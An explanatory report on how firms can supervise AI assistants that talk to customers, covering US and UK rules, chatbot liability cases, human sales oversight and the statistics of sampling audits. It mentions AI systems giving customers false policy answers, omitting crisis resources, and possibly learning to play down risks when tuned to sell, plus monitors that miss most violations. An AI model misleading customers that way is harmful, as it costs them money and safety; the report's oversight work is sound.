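US law on artificial voices mostly governs whether a firm may place a call, and does little to control what the voice says. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice". In February 2024, a few weeks after New Hampshire voters received calls in a fake Joe Biden voice, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that this phrase includes AI-generated voices.

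A firm generally needs people's consent before an AI phones them, and the FCC's rules require written consent for most marketing calls. The caller must also identify the business, and a marketing call must give people a way to opt out of further calls. Recipients can sue for $500 for each unlawful call, or up to $1,500 if the firm broke the law knowingly. Ten thousand AI sales calls without consent could cost a firm $5 million at the lower rate.

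In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court held that trial courts don't have to follow the FCC's interpretation of the Act. A judge could therefore decide afresh whether a conversational AI uses an "artificial voice", although the term seems to fit.

The consent rules apply only to calls that the firm makes, so they do not protect a customer who calls a brokerage and reaches an AI. Whoever places the call, an AI could comply fully with these rules and still misdescribe a fund.

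For brokers, what an AI says on a call again raises the question of how Rule 2210 applies. The rule's three categories cover "written (including electronic)" communications, and FINRA doesn't mention speech in its chatbot answer. Some voice systems compose text and then convert it to sound, so a written version exists just before the customer hears it. FINRA also lists telephone and audio recordings among the public media for which new firms must file their retail communications, which suggests that "electronic" can include speech. But a live call isn't fixed the way a recording is. The rule's provision for unscripted speaking applies to people associated with the firm, so it doesn't obviously cover an AI.

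A firm's written instructions to its AI could be compared to a sales script. FINRA treats a sales script for seminars as a retail communication if the firm uses it with more than 25 retail investors in 30 days, so a principal must approve it. The AI's instructions are also fixed, and a principal could read them in advance. However, they mostly describe how the system should answer, and customers never hear them, so approving them would be more like approving a training manual than a script.

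### Who pays for a wrong answer?

The best-known ruling on a company's liability for its chatbot comes from a Canadian small-claims case against Air Canada. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. It told Moffatt that passengers could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. Air Canada's policy didn't allow claims after travel, and the airline refused the refund.

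In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation over information its chatbot gave a customer. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't responsible for that information, which the tribunal took as a suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected this and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, or about C$812 with interest and fees.

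The airline also pointed out that the chatbot's reply had linked to a page with the correct policy. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a company's website against another. FINRA similarly lets brokers link to further explanation, but they can't use a link to correct a message that is misleading on its face. An AI assistant therefore can't fix a wrong answer about a fund by linking to the prospectus.

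Moffatt's case has limits as a precedent. The tribunal handles small disputes, and its decisions don't bind other courts. It had no evidence about how the chatbot worked, and the conversation took place before the release of ChatGPT, so it may not have involved generative AI. Still, the tribunal's reasoning didn't depend on the technology, because a company has to take reasonable care over any information it publishes for its customers.

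A later American case favoured the company, on quite different facts. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court dismissed a radio host's defamation claim after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that someone had accused the host of embezzlement. OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT could make mistakes, and the journalist neither believed nor published the statement. The court also found that the host had not shown negligence or damages. Moffatt, by contrast, had lost money by relying on an answer from the company whose policy was in question. A customer who asks a brokerage's assistant about the brokerage's own fund is much closer to Moffatt's position, and a general warning about AI mistakes would probably be a weaker defence.

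Customers may not know whether they have a formal route to recourse. EconoTimes reports that in an FCA survey of 5,026 consumers, only 40 per cent recognised that they would have none after getting investment advice from a general-purpose AI tool. A regulated firm's customers have better prospects, but may still have to show that the firm was careless. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, but did not specify what checks would have been enough.

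## How are unscripted human conversations already supervised?

Nobody approves everything that brokers, insurance agents and drug representatives tell customers, so regulated firms have well-established checks on what these employees say. The Federal Trade Commission's *Telemarketing Sales Rule* (2024), for example, requires sellers to keep their scripts on file. Investigators can read the scripts later, but the salesperson may not have followed them.

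Most checks on unscripted conversations apply to the speaker rather than the words. Employees often need to hold a licence or pass an exam before they may sell, and they get regular training. Firms record calls, and supervisors review some of the recordings. Mystery shoppers, who pose as customers and grade what they hear, can check conversations that nobody records. Complaints reveal other problems, and the firm or the regulator can then retrain, suspend or dismiss the person responsible.

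Call-centre supervisors can also listen to a call as it happens. Many phone systems let them speak to the employee without the customer hearing, or take over the call. A supervisor can therefore get a false statement corrected before the customer hangs up, which isn't possible in a later review. But a supervisor can follow only one call at a time, and so misses any false statements made on other calls.

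Regulators can also stop new people from selling. In September 2026, the head of CMS announced a six-month freeze on new brokers for Affordable Care Act health plans, and the freeze now faces a court challenge, according to Marketplace's *Lawsuit challenges freeze on new health insurance brokers ahead of open enrollment* (2026).

### Medicare sales calls

About 100,000 agents and brokers sell private Medicare plans, according to a CMS estimate reported by ThinkAdvisor (2026). Each must score at least 85 per cent on an annual test on Medicare and the plans they sell, according to CMS's *Contract Year 2027 Agent and Broker Compensation Rates* (2026). CMS's *2026 Agent and Broker Training & Testing Guidelines* also list topics an agent must discuss before enrolling anyone, though CMS leaves the wording to the agent. The topics include whether the customer's doctors are in the plan's network,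 whether the plan covers their prescriptions, and whether joining would end their existing coverage.

Commission gives agents a reason to mislead customers. For 2027, insurers may pay an independent agent up to $725 in most states for a new Medicare Advantage member, and up to $363 for each later year. The training guidelines also cover recovering commission when a new member leaves quickly. Recovering it makes misleading sales less profitable.

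In October 2022, CMS extended its recording requirement from telephone enrolments to all calls between customers and the outside firms and agents that sell Medicare plans. Word & Brown's *CMS Issues Medicare Broker Call Recording FAQs* reproduces CMS's answers to agents' questions about the rule. According to those answers, agents had to end the call if a customer refused to allow recording, even if the customer wanted to enrol. The rule covered video calls but not meetings in person.

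The duty has since narrowed to marketing, sales and enrolment calls, and under the 2027 rule firms may delete recordings of marketing and sales calls after six years instead of ten. ThinkAdvisor reports that CMS considered the longer period burdensome and thought very old calls were unlikely to help investigators with current problems.

After complaints about marketing rose sharply, CMS staff listened to some calls themselves. In more than 80 per cent of them, the agent gave inaccurate information or left out something the customer needed to make an informed choice. Some agents said that if a plan didn't cover a customer's medicine, the doctor could tell the plan and the plan would simply add the medicine. Others wrongly said that "nothing would change" when customers asked whether their current coverage would stay the same.

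The finding that 80 per cent of calls were bad may not apply to all Medicare sales calls. CMS (2022) told insurers that it had reviewed "hundreds of audio calls", but its published answers don't explain how staff chose them. Since complaints prompted the review, staff may have concentrated on the worst sellers. The type of call is also unclear. CMS's answers describe recordings from agents and call centres, whereas Ranganathan, in *CMS Heightens Oversight of TPMO Marketing Programs, Restricts TV Advertisements*, attributes the figure to secret shopping, in which CMS rang numbers from advertisements.

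CMS found far fewer problems when it sent mystery shoppers to public sales events in autumn 2013. The shoppers completed 1,320 visits and found no fault at 1,133 of them, or about 86 per cent, according to CMS's *CY2014 Annual Election Period Marketing Surveillance Summary Report* (2014). More than half of the 305 faults concerned plan-rating sheets, sign-in sheets and notices for people who speak other languages. Only 46 fell into the categories for misleading, unsupported or inappropriate statements, such as an agent's warning that two named rivals would probably go out of business. CMS had targeted areas with vulnerable customers and considered insurers' past performance, so a random sample of events might have shown a lower rate of faults.

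An agent giving a prepared talk to a room that may include a government shopper probably has fewer chances to make a mistake than one answering questions on the phone. The two reviews also took place years apart and used different criteria. There is therefore no single human error rate to compare an AI with. To show that its AI misleads fewer customers than its salespeople do, a firm would have to grade both on the same kinds of conversation with the same checklist.

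Approved answers also help only if people use them. In 2004 the GAO made 420 test calls to Medicare's public help line, whose staff were given written scripts to answer from. *Accuracy of Responses from the 1-800-MEDICARE Help Line Should Be Improved* (2004) reports that 61 per cent of the calls got accurate answers, 29 per cent got inaccurate ones, and the rest got no answer. About a third of the answers given were therefore wrong, largely because staff didn't seem to find and use the right script. The help line wasn't selling plans, so sales commission can't explain these errors.

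### Brokers' calls and letters

US brokers must pass qualification exams and register with FINRA, which can fine, suspend or bar them. FINRA's supervision rule, Rule 3110, requires firms to have procedures for spotting things such as complaints. Beyond that, each firm decides, based on risk, how many of its brokers' letters and emails to individual customers to review.

FINRA doesn't require most firms to record their phone calls. The main exception is Rule 3170, often called the taping rule, which applies to firms that employ many people from brokerages that regulators expelled or deregistered over their sales practices. For a firm with at least 20 registered staff, the threshold is 20 per cent of them. The firm must then record all its registered staff's calls with customers and potential customers for three years, and review the recordings. The rule targets firms whose staff's work history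 suggests a risk, and a regulator could similarly apply closer checks to any AI system whose earlier versions had misled customers.

In Britain, the FCA's *COBS 4.8 Cold calls and other promotions that are not in writing* restricts when firms may approach retail customers and how their representatives behave. A firm may cold-call customers only if their existing relationship with it leads them to expect such calls, or if the call is about certain mainstream investments. A representative who promotes an investment orally away from the firm's premises must choose an appropriate time of day, say at the start who they are and why they are calling, and stop when the customer asks. These duties would be fairly easy to build into an AI caller, but it would be much harder to ensure that everything it said about the investment was fair.

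Neither regulator appears to publish an error rate for brokers' conversations, so there is nothing to set beside the Medicare figures.

### Drug representatives

Drug companies send representatives to doctors to promote their medicines. The US had about 60,000 such representatives in 2013, down from 105,000 in 2006, according to *Medicines Information and the Regulation of the Promotion of Pharmaceuticals*. A company's review committee approves the brochures that representatives carry, but it can't approve the conversation. The British industry's code also requires companies to certify the briefing material for representatives' visits. This is probably the closest precedent for approving an AI's instructions. It has the same weakness, because a representative can read a sound briefing and still give a misleading talk.

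*Medicines Information and the Regulation of the Promotion of Pharmaceuticals* summarises a study by Mintzes and colleagues of 1,692 promotions by drug representatives to family doctors in four cities in Canada, the US and France. The researchers decided beforehand on the minimum safety information a doctor would need, and found that representatives provided it only 2 per cent of the time. Representatives rarely mentioned serious side effects, even for drugs that carry the FDA's most prominent warning.

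Two older Finnish studies found a milder version of the same pattern. Medical students and doctors attended 46 presentations in one study and 69 in the other, and filled in questionnaires afterwards. *Medicines information provided by pharmaceutical representatives* reports that the representatives explained what the drug was for in at least 90 per cent of presentations. They mentioned side effects in only 27 to 41 per cent, and said which patients shouldn't take the drug in 25 to 34 per cent.

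Complaints are a poor remedy for omitted risks, because a doctor who never hears about a risk doesn't know to complain. Canada nevertheless relies on complaints to enforce its voluntary and industry-run codes on medicine promotion. *Complaints about Violations of Voluntary and Pharmaceutical Industry-Run Medicine Promotion Codes* reports that a 1997 evaluation found substantial weaknesses in their enforcement.

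### How many conversations does anyone check?

The rules for Medicare agents, brokers and drug representatives generally don't set a share of conversations that a firm must review, and there are few reliable figures for how much firms review in practice. Companies that sell call-analysis software often put the usual share at a few per cent or less, but they have an interest in making it sound low.

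CMS has instead encouraged insurers to focus on where problems are most likely. In 2022 it advised them to track complaints against each agent and to look for agents whose customers leave their plans unusually soon, as Ranganathan describes. Early departures can point to a misleading sale that no customer reported. CMS also advised insurers to examine the organisations behind the agents with the most complaints.

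### Which of these checks work on an AI?

Of the methods used to supervise human conversations, recording transfers best to AI. A firm can keep a transcript of every AI conversation and search them for a particular claim. If an insurer's AI had told people that a plan would add any medicine their doctor asked for, the insurer could find nearly everyone who received that answer and write to them. It would struggle to do the same for agents' in-person meetings, which CMS doesn't require anyone to record. But someone has to review the recordings to find problems, and CMS found the bad Medicare calls only when complaints led its staff to listen.

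Mystery shopping can also be used to test AI conversations, and outsiders can do it without the firm's help. Georgetown University researchers who posed as shoppers for Affordable Care Act plans found misleading and false claims, according to Law360's *'Secret Shoppers' Get ACA Plan Runaround*. Someone testing an AI would need to ask the same question several times, because the answer may vary, and should also ask it in several languages. CMS found no faults at 86 per cent of the 2013 Medicare events held in English, but at only 80 per cent of those held in other languages.

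Qualification tests would need to change for AI. A human agent can pass the Medicare test with 15 per cent of the answers wrong, and the test measures what agents know more than how they sell. A firm can test an AI far more rigorously by putting it through thousands of practice conversations before it talks to customers. An annual test makes sense for people because an agent who passes in September will be much the same in December. But an AI's test results may no longer hold once the vendor updates the model, which can happen overnight, or the firm changes a line of the AI's instructions. The firm should therefore retest the AI after every significant change, and it needs a say in when the vendor's updates take effect.

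An insurer with 500 agents can compare them and see that one attracts ten times as many complaints as the rest. If a single AI handles every conversation, the insurer has to compare versions of the system, topics or groups of customers instead. People can't listen live to conversations at scale, but a supervisor could still take over the few that an automated monitor flags.

Personal discipline is the hardest check to replace because an AI has no licence or career to lose. Withdrawing a faulty system protects future customers, much as dismissing a bad agent does, but penalties can deter only the firm and its managers. An AI earns no commission, which removes one of the motives human agents have to mislead. But the firm still profits from each sale, and if it tunes the AI to sell more, the AI may learn to play down risks, much as drug representatives do.

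The main argument against treating an AI like a salesperson is that one fault can recur in every conversation. A salesperson who wrongly believes that plans will add any medicine on request might mislead a few hundred customers a year. If an AI with the same fault held one million conversations a month, and one customer in 20 asked about an uncovered medicine, it could mislead 50,000 people in the first month.

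People who share training and incentives also share faults, so this contrast, though real, is easy to overstate. In Mintzes's study, almost all of the representatives' promotions across three countries fell short of the same minimum standard. A fault in an AI may also be easier to fix once somebody finds it. Staff on the Medicare help line got many calls wrong even though they had written answers to work from. A firm can correct an AI's instructions once and the change will reach every later conversation, but the firm must then check that the AI follows the new instruction and that the change hasn't made other answers worse.

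## What can reviewing a sample of conversations prove?

A firm can keep a transcript of every AI conversation, but it can't afford to have people read them all. In a sampling audit, people review some of the conversations and draw a conclusion about the rate of violations in the rest, such as "fewer than one conversation in 100 contains a violation". How low a rate the firm can claim depends mostly on how many conversations its reviewers read.

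### When reviewers find nothing wrong

Suppose a firm picks *n* conversations at random and its reviewers find no violations. The true violation rate, *p*, may still be above zero, because the sample could have missed the violations by chance. Each conversation has a probability of 1 − *p* of being compliant, so the probability that all *n* are compliant is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If the true rate were 5 per cent, the probability of finding no violations would be about 60 per cent in a sample of ten and less than 1 per cent in a sample of 100.

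By convention, the 95 per cent upper limit is the rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With a clean sample of 300 conversations, the upper limit is about 1 per cent.

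| Upper limit on the violation rate | Conversations needed, all clean | Reading time at ten minutes each | Violations still possible in one million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | about 50 hours | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 500 hours | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 5,000 hours | 100 |

Lowering the limit tenfold takes ten times as much reading. Reading the sample in the last row would take about 31 full-time reviewers a month, far fewer than the 1,040 needed to read everything. But the result would still be consistent with 100 violations a month.

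Drug-safety specialists have the same problem when a side effect doesn't appear in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the rule in medical literature to 1975 and describes how regulators expect companies to use it. In *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, researchers planned to study a painkiller in 1,250 patients. If none had liver problems, the researchers could put the true rate below 2.4 per 1,000. They expected a few cases, so they added a comparison group who didn't take the drug. A firm could similarly compare its AI with its human staff.

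The rule of three also helps in interpreting reports of AI systems with no recorded failures. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), physicians watched 100 conversations between patients and a medical AI, ready to step in, and never had to stop one for safety reasons. By the rule, up to 3 per cent of such conversations might still need stopping. None of the 100 patients needed emergency care, so the study couldn't show how the AI would handle a patient who did.

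### When reviewers find violations

The rule of three works only when reviewers find no violations. If they find *x* violations, the upper limit is the value of *p* at which the chance of finding *x* or fewer is 5 per cent. The exact calculation adds up the binomial probabilities of finding each number of violations from 0 to *x*, and most spreadsheet programs can do it.

With 299 conversations, one violation raises the upper limit from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent, and three raise it to about 2.6 per cent. To claim a limit of 1 per cent, a firm needs a sample of 473 with one violation, 628 with two and 773 with three.

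The firm has to choose the sample size before it starts. If it reads 299 conversations, finds a violation and keeps extending the sample until the result is acceptable, it gives itself several chances to pass, and the 95 per cent confidence level no longer holds. Some newer tests, such as those described in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026), stay valid no matter when the auditor stops.

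Many published intervals also have a lower limit and allow a 2.5 per cent chance of error at each end. This raises the upper limit for a clean sample from about 3/*n* to about 3.7/*n*, so two reports of the same clean sample can give different upper limits.

*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of a customer-support AI from the company T-Tech that answers questions about a scheme rewarding customers for referring friends. Trained assessors checked 722 randomly chosen segments of its conversations for critical errors, without knowing which system had written the replies. An error counted only if at least three of five assessors agreed on it. They found critical errors in 0.7 per cent of the segments, which works out at five. The reported 95 per cent interval is 0.3 to 1.6 per cent, and the exact binomial method gives 0.2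 to 1.6 per cent. The true rate could therefore be more than twice the observed rate, but it is very unlikely to be near the company's maximum of 5 per cent.

The rate also depends heavily on what counts as an error. When assessors in the same trial looked for consultation errors of any kind, they found at least one in 9.3 per cent of the AI's interactions, compared with 25.9 per cent for the older scripted bot. After launch, reviewers recorded errors in 1,644 of 13,615 consultations, or about 12 per cent. The 0.7 per cent and 12 per cent figures are both accurate, but they give very different impressions when quoted alone.

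### Rare and serious violations

Suppose that in ten of a firm's one million monthly conversations, the AI tells retired people to put all their savings into one risky fund. The firm reviews a random 1 per cent, or 10,000 conversations, which takes about 1,700 hours. Each of those ten has a 99 per cent chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance of missing all ten is 0.99^10, or about 90 per cent.

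A sample of 10,000 conversations with no violations would still show that the violation rate is probably below 0.03 per cent. That limit allows up to 300 bad conversations a month, so the sample can't rule out ten. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one of the ten, the firm would have to read about 26 per cent of all its conversations, which would take some 43,000 hours.

This happened on a smaller scale in an audit of Ash, a mental-health AI made by Slingshot AI. For *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 20,000 conversations from September and December 2025. A second AI read all of them for signs of suicide risk or self-harm, and clinicians reviewed those it flagged but Ash's own safety classifier had missed. They found three conversations about self-harm in which Ash had given no crisis resources, such as a helpline number.

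Clinicians also reviewed 600 conversations drawn at random from the same 20,000, without knowing what either program had decided. They found no failures, but the sample had only about a 9 per cent chance of including any of the three known ones. Stamatis and colleagues correctly report an upper limit of 0.5 per cent on the failure rate, and acknowledge that a sample of this size can miss rare failures.

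Even the 0.5 per cent is less reassuring than it sounds, because only six of the 600 conversations involved suicide risk or self-harm. Ash gave crisis resources in all six, but most of the other 594 conversations did not test whether it would. For a person at risk, the relevant figure is how often Ash fails people like them, and six successes out of six are compatible with a failure rate as high as 39 per cent.

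The same applies to a broker or an insurer. If one customer in 20 asks whether a plan covers a particular medicine, a random sample of 299 conversations will include about 15 with that question. If all 15 answers were correct, the upper limit on the error rate for that question is about 18 per cent. A firm that wants a limit of 1 per cent for its medicine answers needs to review 299 conversations about medicines.

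Researchers who study rare failures in language models can often establish only an upper limit on the failure rate. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), direct sampling produced no failures for 30 of the 49 rates the researchers wanted to measure.

### Why the share reviewed matters little

Managers tend to describe their checks as a percentage, such as 1 per cent of calls, but a large firm learns far more about its violation rate than a small one does from checking the same percentage. A firm with one million conversations would review 10,000 transcripts, and if all are clean, the upper limit on its violation rate is 0.03 per cent. A firm with 5,000 conversations would review 50 transcripts, and if all are clean, the limit is about 6 per cent.

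Precision depends on the number of conversations reviewed because every random pick has the same chance, *p*, of being a violation, however many conversations the firm has. The firm's total matters only when the sample is a large part of it. For a limit of 1 per cent, a firm with 1,000 conversations would need to read about 260 of them instead of 299.

Under guidelines from US bank regulators' joint council (FFIEC, 2017), examiners checking mortgage records draw the same number of loan files, 79, from any register with between 501 and 100,000 entries. That is about 16 per cent of the smallest register in the range and less than 0.1 per cent of the largest.

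### What counts as one observation?

A firm that reads 300 conversations, each with ten replies from the AI, can't claim a limit of 0.1 per cent on the grounds that it has checked 3,000 replies, because replies in the same conversation aren't independent. If the AI mistakes a customer's pension for an ordinary savings account in its first reply, it may repeat the mistake in the next nine, and if it gets the account right, the next nine are more likely to be right as well.

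Survey statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of replies by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of replies per conversation and *r* measures how closely those replies resemble each other, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). With ten replies per conversation and an *r* of 0.5, the 3,000 replies are equivalent to about 545 independent ones. If *r* is 1, they are equivalent to only 300. Few firms will know their *r*, so counting conversations is safer.

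The sample also has to be random in practice. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) reports that, to check an automated judge of abusive messages, a person reviewed the first rows of each data file instead of a fresh random selection. In one file, five of the seven genuine cases were in the first 22 rows, so the check made genuine cases look more common than they were. The paper also warns that one of its intervals is only nominal because the conversations behind it were clustered.

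Some conversations may have no chance of being selected. Stamatis and colleagues could sample only users who had agreed to share their data for research, and those users may differ from the rest. A call centre's sample might miss calls that dropped or that the recording system failed to save. US auditors have a strict rule for missing documents in *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the PCAOB, the board that oversees company audits. If treating every missing item as wrong would change the auditor's conclusion, the auditor has to look for other evidence. A firm could apply the same test to missing transcripts by counting each one as a violation.

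### Starting again after each update

Like a test result, a clean sample may no longer reflect how the system behaves once the model or its instructions change. Even if the firm argues that a change was too small to affect the violation rate, it would need a new sample to test that claim.

If a firm spreads a sample of 2,995 conversations evenly over a month and the vendor updates the model on day 20, only about a third of the sample comes from the new version. If that third is all clean, the limit for the new version is about 0.3 per cent, not 0.1 per cent. A firm that changes its system every week and wants a limit of 0.1 per cent for each version would need to spend about 2,000 hours a month reading conversations.

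The violation rate can also change without an update, because customers' questions change. A brokerage's AI that does well in a calm market may do badly in the week of a crash, when worried customers ask whether they should sell. The error rate for T-Tech's AI was higher after launch than in the trial, but Stoianov and colleagues caution that the mix of customers and the way conversations were chosen for review may have differed.

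### Random, stratified and risk-based samples

In a simple random sample, every conversation has the same chance of selection. This method is easy to explain and gives a fair estimate of the overall rate, but reviewers spend most of their time on harmless exchanges about passwords and opening hours.

To draw a stratified sample, a firm divides the conversations into groups, or strata, for example by topic or language, and then picks randomly from each. This guarantees that reviewers see some conversations from every group. If violation rates differ between groups, it can also make the overall estimate more precise, provided the firm chooses sensibly how many conversations to review from each.

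*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) tested this on a language model's answers to exam questions, grouped by the model's confidence. With 200 human-checked answers, the estimated accuracy was typically off by 4.56 percentage points when each group got the same number of checks, and by 2.46 points when checks were proportional to group size. By the standard formula, a simple random sample of 200 would have been off by about 2.8 points. Checking the same number of answers in each group was therefore worse than not grouping them at all, because small groups got checks that would have been more useful in large ones.

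Reviewing equal numbers of conversations from each group still makes sense if the firm wants to know about each group separately, because the average can hide large differences between them. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* reports 88 per cent overall agreement between human readers and an AI that extracted patients' social circumstances from clinical notes, but accuracy in individual categories ranged from 58 to 100 per cent.

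A risk-based sample concentrates on the conversations most likely to contain violations, such as those that mention guaranteed returns, led to a complaint or set off an automated monitor. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes one used by Grow Therapy, a US mental-health company whose AI coach had held about 350,000 conversations. A separate AI scores every conversation. Clinicians prioritize safety alerts, and review low-scoring and unusually long conversations more often than others. They confirmed quality problems about four times as often in flagged conversations as in unflagged ones. Several of the paper's authors work for the company, and the paper doesn't report how many conversations the clinicians read.

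Risk-based review can find faults that a firm would otherwise miss. Grow Therapy's clinicians noticed that the coach tended to side with clients in their arguments with other people, and traced this partly to how much of the earlier conversation it was given. The company reduced that amount, and the coach's scores on this point improved.

### Weighting the results

A risk-based sample gives a misleading overall rate unless the firm adjusts for how it chose the conversations. Suppose a monitor flags 50,000 of one million conversations, and reviewers read 500 flagged and 500 unflagged ones:

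| Group | Conversations | Reviewed | Violations found | Rate in group | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50,000 | 500 | 40 | 8% | 4,000 |
| Unflagged | 950,000 | 500 | 5 | 1% | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 45 | | 13,500 |

The reviewers found violations in 45 of 1,000 conversations, or 4.5 per cent. But each flagged conversation they read represents 100 conversations, and each unflagged one represents 1,900. Weighting the results accordingly gives an estimated 13,500 conversations with violations in one million, or 1.35 per cent, which is less than a third of the unweighted figure.

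The weighted figures also show that most violations are in conversations the monitor passed, even though flagged conversations are eight times as likely to contain one. A firm that reviewed only flagged conversations would miss all the violations in the passed ones, an estimated 9,500. That estimate is very uncertain because it rests on five cases, and its exact 95 per cent interval runs from about 3,000 to 22,000. Even if reviewers had found no violations in the 500 unflagged conversations they sampled, the upper limit would be about 5,700.

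Grow Therapy includes a random sample of unflagged conversations as a baseline for this reason. Other firms use review only to find faults, not to estimate an overall rate. *MATRI* (2026) describes weekly reviews of a maternal-health assistant's conversations to look for recurring failures, and says explicitly that they weren't meant to produce a single safety rate. That is a legitimate use of a sample, provided nobody later quotes the share of bad conversations as if it applied to all users.

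Weighted sampling can also greatly reduce the number of checks needed. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) selected items by risk within each stratum, then weighted the results to remove the bias. For a program that misread about 1 per cent of handwritten digits, 100 checks chosen this way gave an average squared error about one-ninth that of 100 random checks. A random sample would have needed roughly 900 checks to do as well.

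The gain depends on how well the risk score predicts errors. For a program that classified breast tumours, risk-based selection on its own was slightly worse than random selection because the score pointed to the wrong cases, though adding strata more than made up for this. These tasks also had known right answers. A risk score would probably be worse at predicting which conversations a compliance officer will find misleading, so a firm shouldn't count on a ninefold saving.

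### When reviewers make mistakes

All of these calculations assume that reviewers recognise every violation they read. If they spot only four out of five, a sensitivity of 80 per cent, a clean sample of 299 supports a limit of 1.25 per cent instead of 1 per cent. The firm would need a clean sample of 373 to support the 1 per cent limit, or 598 if sensitivity were 50 per cent.

False alarms inflate the measured violation rate more when violations are rarer. Suppose a reviewer reads 10,000 conversations, ten of which contain violations, and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the compliant ones. The reviewer will report about 110 violations, of which about 100 are mistakes, so the measured rate will be about 11 times the true one. A second reviewer can correct most of this by checking the 110 flagged conversations. Violations that the first reviewer missed are harder to find, because someone would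 have to reread the other 9,890.

Reviewers who agree can still miss the same errors. Two psychologists in the Ash audit agreed on 332 of 343 conversations, or 97 per cent, and a third settled the rest. T-Tech's rule that three of five assessors must agree protects against one person's mistaken objection, but it also discards any real error that only two of them noticed.

Sensitivity probably falls as the AI improves, because violations become rarer. Scult and colleagues cite research on vigilance which found that even motivated people struggle to watch for rare events for more than half an hour. At a violation rate of 0.1 per cent and ten minutes per conversation, a reviewer would see one violation about every 167 hours, or roughly once a month of full-time work. The firm can measure the effect by adding known violations to the reviewers' queue and counting how many they catch.

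Reviewers can miss errors in the conversations they read, and reading more conversations doesn't solve this problem. The PCAOB calls it nonsampling risk and notes that an auditor could examine every transaction and still fail to notice an error. The reviewer may also lack the information to recognise one. Stoianov and colleagues gave their assessors the customer's records as well as the conversation, since a reply such as "your bonus will arrive on Friday" can look fine to someone who can't see the account.

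### What rate is acceptable?

Statistics can show that a violation rate is probably below 1 per cent, but someone still has to decide whether 1 per cent is good enough. Financial auditors decide this before they draw the sample. When they test whether a company follows its own procedures, such as getting a manager's approval before each payment, they set a "tolerable rate" of failures. The PCAOB suggests 5 per cent or less if the auditor will rely heavily on the procedure, and 10 per cent or more if other evidence supports the same conclusion.

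Those rates take little work to test. If a sample of 59 items contains no violations, the violation rate is probably below 5 per cent, and 29 items are enough for a limit of 10 per cent. A firm could therefore show in about five hours of reading that its AI's violation rate is probably below the one in ten that FINRA's staff find in filed advertisements.

But auditors have a reason to be lenient that doesn't apply to AI conversations. The PCAOB notes that a payment without the required approval may still be a proper payment, so a 5 per cent failure rate in the approval procedure usually means a lower rate of errors in the accounts. In an AI conversation, the misleading statement is often itself the violation. At one million conversations a month, a 5 per cent tolerance would allow 50,000 conversations with violations.

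Under FFIEC's test, bank examiners work in two stages to save time. For a register with between 501 and 100,000 mortgages, they first check 35 files from a sample of 79. If no type of information, such as the loan amount, has more than one error, they can stop. Otherwise they check the remaining 44, and if any type has four or more errors in total, the bank normally has to correct it throughout the register. Even if 10 per cent of a bank's loan amounts were wrong, the examiners would have about a 12 per cent chance of stopping after the first 35 files.

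A single tolerance makes little sense when violations range from a missing routine disclosure to a false promise of guaranteed returns. A firm could accept a rate of 2 per cent for the first and 0.01 per cent for the second, and choose its samples accordingly. T-Tech's 5 per cent maximum, which applied only to critical errors, would be high for a firm selling investments.

The PCAOB tells auditors to examine individually, rather than sample, any item for which they can't justify the risk of missing an error. A brokerage could likewise have someone read every conversation after which a customer moved more than, say, $100,000, and sample the rest.

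Auditors also look at the cause of each error as well as the count, and if they discover fraud, they reconsider much more than the item in question. If a reviewer finds one conversation in which the AI promised guaranteed returns, the firm should search all its transcripts for similar promises, even if the overall error rate is still within its tolerance.

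## What can testing before release show?

A sampling audit reviews conversations that customers have already had, so a fault has usually misled someone by the time a reviewer finds it. A firm can look for faults earlier by testing the system before release. It puts the AI through practice conversations, grades the replies against the content rules, and lets customers use the system only if the results are good enough. A principal could then approve the system as a whole instead of each message, as at least one response to FINRA's July 2026 proposals recommends.

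The principal would have to approve an AI assistant with a specific model version, instructions from the firm, source documents, and settings such as how long the model reasons before answering. Changing any of these can change what customers read, so each change would call for a new approval. FINRA's voluntary suggestions include a formal review by both business and technology experts, and tests of privacy, integrity, reliability and accuracy. They don't include a pass mark.

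### Turning rules into test cases

A tester can't check directly whether an AI is "fair and balanced". Someone who knows the rules first has to work out what a breach would look like in a conversation, for example:

| Rule | A customer's question | The reply fails if it |
|---|---|---|
| Brokers may not predict performance | What will $10,000 in this fund be worth in five years? | gives a forecast, or implies that past returns will continue |
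| Brokers must balance risks and benefits | I only want to know how much it pays. Can you tell me? | gives the yield without the main risks |
| Brokers may not leave out material facts | Has the fund really paid out every month for ten years? | says yes without explaining that some payments returned investors' own capital |
| Medicare agents must discuss whether a plan covers the customer's prescriptions | If my medicine isn't covered, can my doctor just ask for it? | says that the plan will add any medicine a doctor requests |

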